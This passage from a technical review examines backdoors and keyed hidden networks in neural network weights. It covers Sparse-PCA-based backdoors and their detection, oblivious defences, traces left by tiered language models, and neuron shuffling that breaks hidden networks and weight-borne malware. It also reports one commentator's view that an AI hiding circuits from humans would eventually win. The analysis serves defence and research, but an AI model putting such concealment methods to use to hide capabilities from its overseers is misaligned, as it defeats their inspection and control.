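The attacker chooses a secret direction s among the features, then trains a faint pattern that pushes the features of any picture along it. The pattern changes each colour value by at most 24 on a scale of 255. In the altered layers, the weights w that feed a given output become

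w + η + ξ·s

Here η is random noise in every weight and ξ is a random number for that output. The attacker gives the target class the largest ξ in the last layer, so the pattern raises that class's score the most. Ordinary pictures should have little of the secret direction in their features, so their scores should change less.

The backdoor would work without the noise, which is added for the proof. Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored network with a reference network whose weights are w + η. An inspector who subtracts w from both is left with noise for the reference network and noise plus a secret direction for the backdoored one. Telling these apart is the Sparse PCA problem. Here, θ is the variance of ξ divided by the variance of the noise.

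They tested each of the nine combinations of three networks and three datasets ten times. ConvNet is a small convolutional network and ViT is a vision transformer. The last column shows the attack success rate after 20 epochs of fine-tuning the fully connected layers on clean pictures numbering about 1% of the training set. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, original → backdoored | Attack success | After fine-tuning |
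|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 → 74.1 | 99.5 | 99 or more |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 → 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5 → 97.3 | 99.6 | 99 or more |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 → 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 → 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9 → 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 → 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 → 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
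| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0 → 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

The attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 but was less reliable elsewhere. On the traffic signs, success rates typically varied by 24 to 29 points between runs. On SVHN, the attack on the ConvNet succeeded 75.5% of the time, but the altered weights don't account for all of that, because the pattern also fooled the original network 28.6% of the time. Choudhary and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at 1.5 to 8.5 points, but their results range from 0.2 to 9.1.

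Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the backdoor in two cases and barely affected it in three. It restored ordinary accuracy much more consistently, often within one epoch, which might wrongly convince a user that the network was clean.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Choudhary and colleagues ran three detectors on the backdoored networks and on the noisy reference networks. All three try to reconstruct a trigger. The detectors' average advantage was 0.12, which the paper describes as close to random guessing. Adding up the results for all nine combinations gives a clearer picture:

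| Detector | Backdoored networks flagged, out of 90 | Reference networks flagged, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 |

Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE could not usefully tell the two groups apart, though UNICORN may have had a slight ability to do so. The 0.12 figure is an average of absolute differences, so it would be above zero even if every detector guessed at random.

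None of these detectors was designed for this attack. Choudhary and colleagues argue that they don't need to test one that was designed for it, because their theorem covers every efficient detector. But the theorem requires θ to be well below k·√(log d / t), where t is now the number of altered outputs. For ResNet-18 with ten classes, d is 512 and k is 22, so the bound is about 17. In the experiments, θ for this network ranged from roughly 9,200 to 25,600. For the other two networks, θ also exceeded the bound by a factor of hundreds.

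The paper answers that the ratio of θ to k does not rise systematically with d across the three networks, which is compatible with a condition about ever larger networks. But three sizes can't establish such a trend, and the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about a network of any particular size. Even if its condition held, the theorem wouldn't provide an estimate of how long detection would take. Cryptographers can calculate how long a key must be to make an attack hopeless, but nobody can yet make the equivalent calculation here.

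The accuracy results confirm that the guarantee doesn't apply to these networks. The noise alone changed average accuracy by at most 0.24 points, but the backdoor lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 7 to 9 points. An inspector who knows the original weights and has ordinary test pictures, as the theorem allows, could often identify the backdoored ResNet-18 by measuring its accuracy.

Subtracting the original weights would probably be even more effective. In the altered columns of ResNet-18, the squared length of the planted part was on average 18 to 50 times that of the noise, so ordinary PCA should find the secret direction easily. An attacker could prevent this by keeping the original weights private, which is impossible if they started from a well-known public model.

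Using a noisy network as the reference is also questionable. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must treat the noisy network as clean because it behaves like the original. In their tests, the two networks gave the same answer for 97.2% to nearly 100% of pictures. But honest suppliers don't usually add random noise to the last layer of a finished classifier, so an inspector with the original could reject any copy with unexplained noise and raise few false alarms among published networks.

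The attack is also limited because it alters only fully connected layers. ResNet-18 and ViT each have only one such layer, so passing the signal from one altered layer to another was tested only on ConvNet, which has two. Users often replace the last layer when they adapt a classifier to new categories, which would remove all the planted weights from ResNet-18 or ViT.

### Proofs for permutations and masks

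None of these average-case proofs covers a network hidden by a permutation or a mask. Extending them would be difficult because a proof needs an exact description of ordinary networks. In the constructions based on Sparse PCA, the attacker adds a small, precisely defined pattern to random numbers. In a TrojanNet, by contrast, joint training shapes every weight, and there is no formula for the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces or for how a carrier's weights differ from it.

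Undetectability needs no proof if a sender publishes an ordinary network and only then searches for a mask or permutation, because the weights contain no evidence of the plan. However, this method requires a long key. No one has proved that a sender can use a short key, and so store the secret function in the weights, without leaving a detectable trace.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

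A user may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the network's answers over many slightly altered copies of an input. This provably removes the effect of any trigger much smaller than the alterations, but an attacker who knows how large the alterations are can use a larger trigger.

They also prove that anyone can rebuild a network, at a similar size and with one extra layer, so that it behaves the same but its gradient is exactly zero for every loss. Fine-tuning then changes nothing. However, an inspector could easily spot this protection, because ordinary networks don't have gradients of exactly zero.

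Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) take a more ambitious approach in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. The defence works out the answer for a given input from the network's responses to random inputs, rather than trusting its response to that input. An attacker can't have altered many of those responses without making the network inaccurate.

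For example, suppose the true rule is y = 2x + 1, and an attacker has made the network answer 100 instead of 7 when x is 3. If the user queries the network at 10 and 20, it returns 21 and 41, and a straight line through these points gives 7 at x = 3. When there are many input variables, the method picks two random points on a line through the input being checked, repeats this several times and takes the median of the results. Each point must be random over the whole range of inputs, because an attacker could corrupt all the points near the input being checked.

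For rules close to linear, the method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of inputs n. The error does grow with n, because the method extends a line well beyond the two points that define it. The basic version guarantees an error of at most 20n times the network's usual error. With 100 inputs, guaranteeing accuracy to within 1 requires a network that is almost always accurate to within 0.0005. A refined version reduces this growth if the errors in the true labels are random rather than malicious.

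Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for some yes-or-no rules, including shallow decision trees. These results apply only if the user knows in advance that the true rule is one of these types, so they don't cover photographs or language, where nobody has such a simple description of the correct answers.

The method for yes-or-no rules would also destroy a network hidden by a permutation, because it produces a new model with none of the old weights. It uses the suspect network only to find out which terms matter, then estimates their sizes from fresh data. The method for linear rules only corrects individual answers, so a receiver could still download the original file and apply the key.

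## Searching released weights for traces, and disrupting a hidden network without finding it

Nobody has proved that a carrier's weights contain no detectable trace of the hidden network, so inspectors have to look for one. Few have tried, and the clearest trace so far is in the tiered language models of El Feghali and colleagues. Users can also shuffle a downloaded network's neurons without searching for a trace. This would probably stop most secret keys from working, even if the user doesn't suspect a hidden network.

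### Small neurons in the tiered models

A tiered model's key swaps certain neurons and attention heads between layers, and private fine-tuning changes only those movable units. El Feghali and colleagues checked whether this fine-tuning affects the units' size, measured as the square root of the sum of their squared weights. After they trained the 180-million-weight model on Spanish or on the invented biographies, many of the movable neurons were smaller than the other neurons in their layer. Randomly chosen groups of neurons showed no such difference.

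They then tried to find the movable units by picking the smallest units in each layer. They gave this attack information that a real inspector might lack, namely how many units the key moves and which weights belong to the same unit. The table gives the attack's F1 scores in percent. F1 combines the share of picks that are correct with the share of movable units found. These shares are equal here because the attack picks as many units as the key moves, so a score of 54% means that 54% of the picks were correct.

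| Units picked | Spanish | Biographies | Three languages, three keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest neurons | 52.2 | 54.3 | 33.3 |
| Smallest attention heads | 30.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Smallest of both kinds | 52.0 | 54.2 | 33.3 |
| Most unusual size, both kinds | 32.5 | 33.6 | 41.3 |

Random picks would probably be correct less than 10% of the time in the one-key models, so the trace is strong. It is weaker in the three-key model, which El Feghali and colleagues attribute to the repeated fine-tuning. Their training settings suggest another explanation, because the Spanish and biography runs included a small penalty on the movable weights and the three-key run did not. Such penalties usually pull weights towards zero, so the trace may come largely from a setting that the developer could turn off.

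Identifying the movable neurons doesn't reveal which ones swap with each other. The key for this model moves 1,756 neurons, and there are more than 10^2,400 ways to pair them. But if an attacker can rebuild the key swap by swap, a list of likely neurons would shorten the search considerably.

An inspector who only wants to know whether a hidden network exists doesn't need the pairs. But El Feghali and colleagues compared units within models they knew were tiered, and did not test whether an inspector could tell a tiered model from an ordinary one, whose neurons also vary in size.

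There is even less evidence about other keyed networks. Li and colleagues found no difference between the weight histograms of carriers and ordinary networks, but histograms ignore each weight's position in the network. The only known sign of a TrojanNet is a second set of batch-normalization averages, which the sender can avoid.

Researchers have worked more on detecting ordinary data, such as malware, hidden in a network's weights, but they disagree about how well detection works. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry*, write that no public method succeeds. Gilkarov and Dubin (2025), in *NeuPerm*, report that classifiers they trained to recognise one hiding method also worked on others. These detectors rely on the effects of writing foreign data into the weights. Joint training writes no such data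 into a TrojanNet, so there is little reason to expect the detectors to work on one.

### Why the carrier's activity doesn't reveal the hidden network

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a network works internally, often by recording its activations, the numbers its neurons output for a given input. Suppose the four-weight layer (2, −1, 1, 3) receives the inputs a and b. As published, it outputs 2a − b and a + 3b. If the key moves the last weight to the front, the hidden layer outputs 3a + 2b and −a + b. However many inputs an inspector tries, the published layer never performs the hidden layer's calculation, because its weights are in a different order.

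Methods that look for modules in the weights have a similar problem. *Modular Training of Neural Networks* (2025) describes how to train networks to form groups of neurons that interfere little with one another, which makes the circuits responsible for particular behaviours smaller and easier to study. But such groups reflect how the weights connect in the published order. In a TrojanNet, every permuted weight belongs to both networks, and the hidden network's connections are scattered almost at random through the carrier, so they don't form a separate module. The hidden networks of Li and colleagues may be easier to find because each is a distinct set of filters.

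In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Guo and colleagues, one contributor worries that hidden circuits could defeat alignment techniques that rely on naturally modular networks. The contributor expects some people to hide circuits on principle, much as they encrypt their email. They think that people hiding circuits and people looking for them would be fairly evenly matched, but that an AI hiding circuits from humans would eventually win. They are more hopeful about "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report what it knows. This method seems unlikely to help against a secret permutation, because the inspector would be questioning the carrier, which can't do the secret task in its published arrangement and so may have nothing to report.

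Recording activations would still work on a machine where the hidden network was running. The carrier's own activity might also contain indirect clues. Joint pretraining teaches a tiered model's carrier to rely less on the movable neurons, so switching off a movable neuron should do less harm than switching off one of the others. El Feghali and colleagues did not test this.

### Shuffling the neurons

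It is possible to destroy a hidden message without finding it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models*, give the example of messages hidden in the last bits of uncompressed pictures. Anyone who suspects this can erase the messages by randomizing those bits in every picture, which doesn't visibly change the pictures. The researchers found that networks also tolerate changes to the last bits of their weights, up to a fairly sharp limit. Randomizing those bits would not remove a TrojanNet, though, because the hidden network uses the same weights as the carrier and should tolerate the changes about as well.

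A function-preserving permutation is more disruptive. It reorders whole neurons and adjusts the next layer to match, so the carrier behaves as before, but a key that refers to positions now moves the wrong weights. For example, suppose the four weights feed two neurons, both inputs are 1, and the next layer has weights (5, 1). The key swaps the middle two of the four weights. The user, who doesn't know the key, swaps the two neurons.

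| | First layer | Next layer | Output as published | Output with the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shuffle | 2, −1, 1, 3 | 5, 1 | 5·1 + 1·4 = 9 | 5·3 + 1·2 = 17 |
| After the shuffle | 1, 3, 2, −1 | 1, 5 | 1·4 + 5·1 = 9 | 1·3 + 5·2 = 13 |

The published output is still 9, but the key no longer produces 17.

Researchers developed this defence against malware stored as data in a network's weights. The most resilient method they tested it against was MaleficNet (2022), which stores the data with enough redundancy to survive random noise, pruning and fine-tuning.

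Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues shuffle each layer's outputs and add a step that puts them back in order before the next layer. This works even in networks with shortcuts between layers, but anyone who obtains the complete shuffled model could read the permutation from the added step and reverse it.

Gilkarov and Dubin avoid this by rearranging the next layer's weights instead. They moved between 76% and 100% of the weights in four image classifiers. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same in three of them and fell by 0.002 percentage points in the fourth. They then hid up to nine malware samples in each network with MaleficNet. Shuffling always weakened the stored signal below the level needed to extract the malware. Shuffles that moved less than 40% of the weights were not enough.

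### Moving every weight in a language model

Gilkarov and Dubin's method moved only about 60% of the weights in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, because the layers in such models must all use the same order for their results. Each layer adds its results, entry by entry, to a running list of numbers for each token. If one layer used a different order, its results would go to the wrong entries.

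Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, reorder the running list in the same way throughout the model. Let X be the list, written as a row, and P the permutation matrix:

1. They reorder the columns of the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists, so each token starts as XP instead of X.
2. They change each layer's incoming weights from W to PᵀW. Since XP·PᵀW = XW, the layer does the same calculation as before.
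3. They reorder its outgoing weights with P, so the results go to the correct entries of the reordered list.
4. They reorder the final weights, which turn the list into predictions, to undo P.

The normalization between layers depends on the average of the squared entries, which is the same in any order. Its scale factors move with the list. Wood and Stringer also shuffle the neurons within each layer separately, and use only derangements, permutations that leave nothing in its original place. Together, these changes move every weight. (Some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS, have extra parameters that need further shuffles.)

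They tested this on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-weight model, by hiding data in one matrix at a time with several methods. Their shuffle destroyed the data in every trial. The older shuffle always destroyed data in the neurons' weights but never in the embedding table, which it doesn't move. It destroyed data in the attention weights in 77% to 98% of trials. It can move those weights only as four blocks per layer, and 7 of the 24 possible orders leave at least two blocks in place, which was sometimes enough to recover the data. The test favours the new shuffle because it hides everything in one matrix, whereas a larger payload would have to extend into parts of the model that the older shuffle does move.

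Wood and Stringer also show that the order of a model's neurons can itself store data, which the same shuffle erases.

In exact arithmetic, the shuffled model would give identical outputs. But computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters slightly. For example, with two significant digits, adding 0.4 to 10 gives 10, and adding another 0.4 still gives 10. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 11. The next table compares the effects of shuffling and quantization on 500 sentences from Wikipedia. It gives the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which is zero if nothing changes, and how often the most likely next token stayed the same. The shuffling figures are the worst of five trials.

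| Change | TinyLlama, divergence | TinyLlama, same token | Mistral 7B, divergence | Mistral 7B, same token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle | 0.0006 | 98.7% | 0.0019 | 98.6% |
| Quantization, Q8_0 | 0.0021 | 97.6% | 0.0010 | 98.4% |
| Quantization, int8 | 0.0163 | 93.2% | 0.0094 | 94.9% |
| Quantization, Q6_K | 0.0213 | 94.6% | 0.1028 | 95.1% |

Q8_0 is the mildest of the three kinds of quantization. Wood and Stringer write in their introduction that shuffling reduces performance less than "near lossless" quantization does. This is true for TinyLlama, but for Mistral 7B the two losses are comparable. At higher numerical precision, the shuffled TinyLlama produced the same token as the unshuffled model every time, which confirms that rounding causes the differences.

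### Would shuffling break a secret key?

These experiments all used hidden data rather than hidden networks. Nobody seems to have shuffled a TrojanNet or a tiered language model and then tested whether the key still worked, so the predictions below are inferences from how each design works.

| Design | How it selects or rearranges weights | Probable effect of a full shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| TrojanNet | Positions of single weights | Key fails |
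| Tiered language model | Positions of neurons and attention heads | Key fails if neurons move within their layers |
| PUSNet and the removable filters of Li and colleagues | Positions of weights or filters | Key fails |
| Amit and colleagues' reversed network | Runs the layers backwards | Hidden network survives |
| Attacks that pruning activates | Mostly by weight size | Misbehaviour usually survives |

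After a TrojanNet is shuffled, applying the key puts each affected layer in a new, essentially random order, and nearly all such orders perform badly.

In a tiered model, moving every weight isn't always enough to disrupt the hidden network. If a user reorders only the running list, each neuron's weights change places but the neuron stays in its slot. The key swaps whole neurons, so it still swaps the right ones and the hidden network works as before. To prevent this, the user also has to shuffle the neurons within each layer, as Wood and Stringer do. The share of weights moved is therefore a poor measure of how well a shuffle protects against a particular key.

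The reversed network survives because the shuffle cancels out in both directions. Running the shuffled layers backwards gives

W₁ᵀ·Pᵀ·ReLU(P·W₂ᵀ·x) = W₁ᵀ·ReLU(W₂ᵀ·x)

which is the original reversed network. Pruning attacks survive because a small weight is still small after it moves. The exception is 2:4 pruning, where shuffling can change which weights are neighbours and therefore which ones the tool deletes.

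A repository could shuffle every uploaded model, but this would also disable many ownership watermarks and the keys held by authorised users of tiered models. Yakushev, Abud and colleagues (2026) treat shuffling as an attack on watermarks and propose a countermeasure.

### Putting the neurons back in order

A receiver who has an unshuffled reference copy of the network might be able to reverse the shuffle. De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023) showed how in *Find the Lady*. They match each shuffled neuron to the original neuron whose weights point in the most similar direction. For example, if fine-tuning changes a neuron's weights from (2, −1) to (2.1, −0.9), its cosine similarity to the original is still 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. Its similarity to another original neuron, with weights (1, 3), is −0.08.

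Researchers shuffled the neurons in one layer of each of nine image and video networks, altered the weights, and then tried to restore the original order. After further training for up to 10% of the original training length, their method returned every neuron to its original position. After 8-bit quantization, it recovered every neuron in eight networks and 98.4% in the ninth. When they deleted 91% of the layer's weights, it still recovered at least 98% of the neurons in eight networks, but only 66% in an object detector. The method also restored a watermark that depends on the neurons' order, which is the closest published test to recovering a hidden network.

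A reference copy helps an owner find a watermark in an altered copy of their network, but it does little for the receiver of a hidden network. A receiver who had the reference copy could apply the key to it and would not need the altered copy.

Without a reference, the sender and receiver could agree on a canonical order that anyone can restore by sorting a shuffled network, such as from the smallest neuron to the largest. But a TrojanNet's key refers to the order of the neurons during training, so the receiver would also have to know how that order relates to the sorted one. For the channels that Gilkarov and Dubin shuffle in ResNet50, describing that relationship would add about 51,000 bits to a key that could otherwise be a password, unless the sender could keep the neurons sorted throughout training.

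Sorting neurons by size is also fragile. In one layer of a trained classifier, De Sousa Trias and colleagues found neurons whose sizes differed by only about 0.00001, so quantization changed their order before it affected accuracy. If a user shuffled a network and then quantized it, sorting by size would probably no longer put the neurons in the same order.

### Fine-tuning, quantization and pruning of the carrier

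Users often alter networks for ordinary reasons, which could accidentally damage a hidden network, but there is almost no direct evidence on this. El Feghali and colleagues fine-tuned the carrier on half of the biographies to see whether it would reveal the rest, but did not report whether the key still worked afterwards.

Fine-tuning a TrojanNet's carrier would probably affect the hidden network much like random noise, because the updates are computed to improve the carrier and reach the hidden network in a scrambled order. Gilkarov and Dubin measured how much noise ordinary classifiers tolerate. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 to every weight lowered accuracy by at most 0.05 points. At 0.001, ResNet50 fell from 80.8% to 48.8%, while the other three networks lost less than half a point. A hidden network might therefore survive light fine-tuning, but how much it could tolerate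 would vary widely from one network to another.

In a tiered model, about 95% of the weights stay in place when the user applies the key, so fine-tuning the carrier's English could even improve the hidden network's English. The secret knowledge is more vulnerable because it depends on the weights that the key moves, and ordinary fine-tuning would change those weights without any penalty for damaging what they store.

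Quantization should be gentler. Both arrangements contain the same rounded weights, so simple rounding should harm the two networks about equally. Deleting the smallest weights should also harm them about equally. Methods such as Wanda and SparseGPT are likely to do more damage to the hidden network, because they use the carrier's activity to decide which weights matter. Removing whole channels changes the shape of the layers, so a key made for the original shape would no longer fit.

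Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, rate the scheme of Li and colleagues as not robust to such changes, but they describe it as a bit-level manipulation when it actually inserts trained filters. Their own attack locks private training data into chosen weights before training begins, and they report that the data survives quantization, pruning and fine-tuning. Users therefore can't rely on ordinary compression to clean a network.

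### Public model repositories

No one seems to have reported finding a covert hidden network in a public model repository. The known examples are models that researchers released openly, such as the tiered models from McGill. Wood and Stringer write that in real attacks with compromised models, attackers have typically hidden malicious payloads in code and data outside the weights.

Criminals use steganography outside neural networks. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues describe SyncCrypt, malware that was hidden in image files and detected by only one of 58 antivirus vendors.

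The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no hidden networks are in circulation, because standard malware scanners aren't designed to look for them. These scanners search files for suspicious bytes or code, and a TrojanNet's file can consist entirely of ordinary-looking weights.

The person who publishes a carrier might not know that it contains a hidden network. Kim and colleagues disguised malicious code as a helpful part of a training toolkit, and 93.3% of participants in their study did not notice it. Similar code could in principle plant a hidden network in a model that an honest developer trains and uploads. The developer might still notice that training took about twice as much computation as it should.
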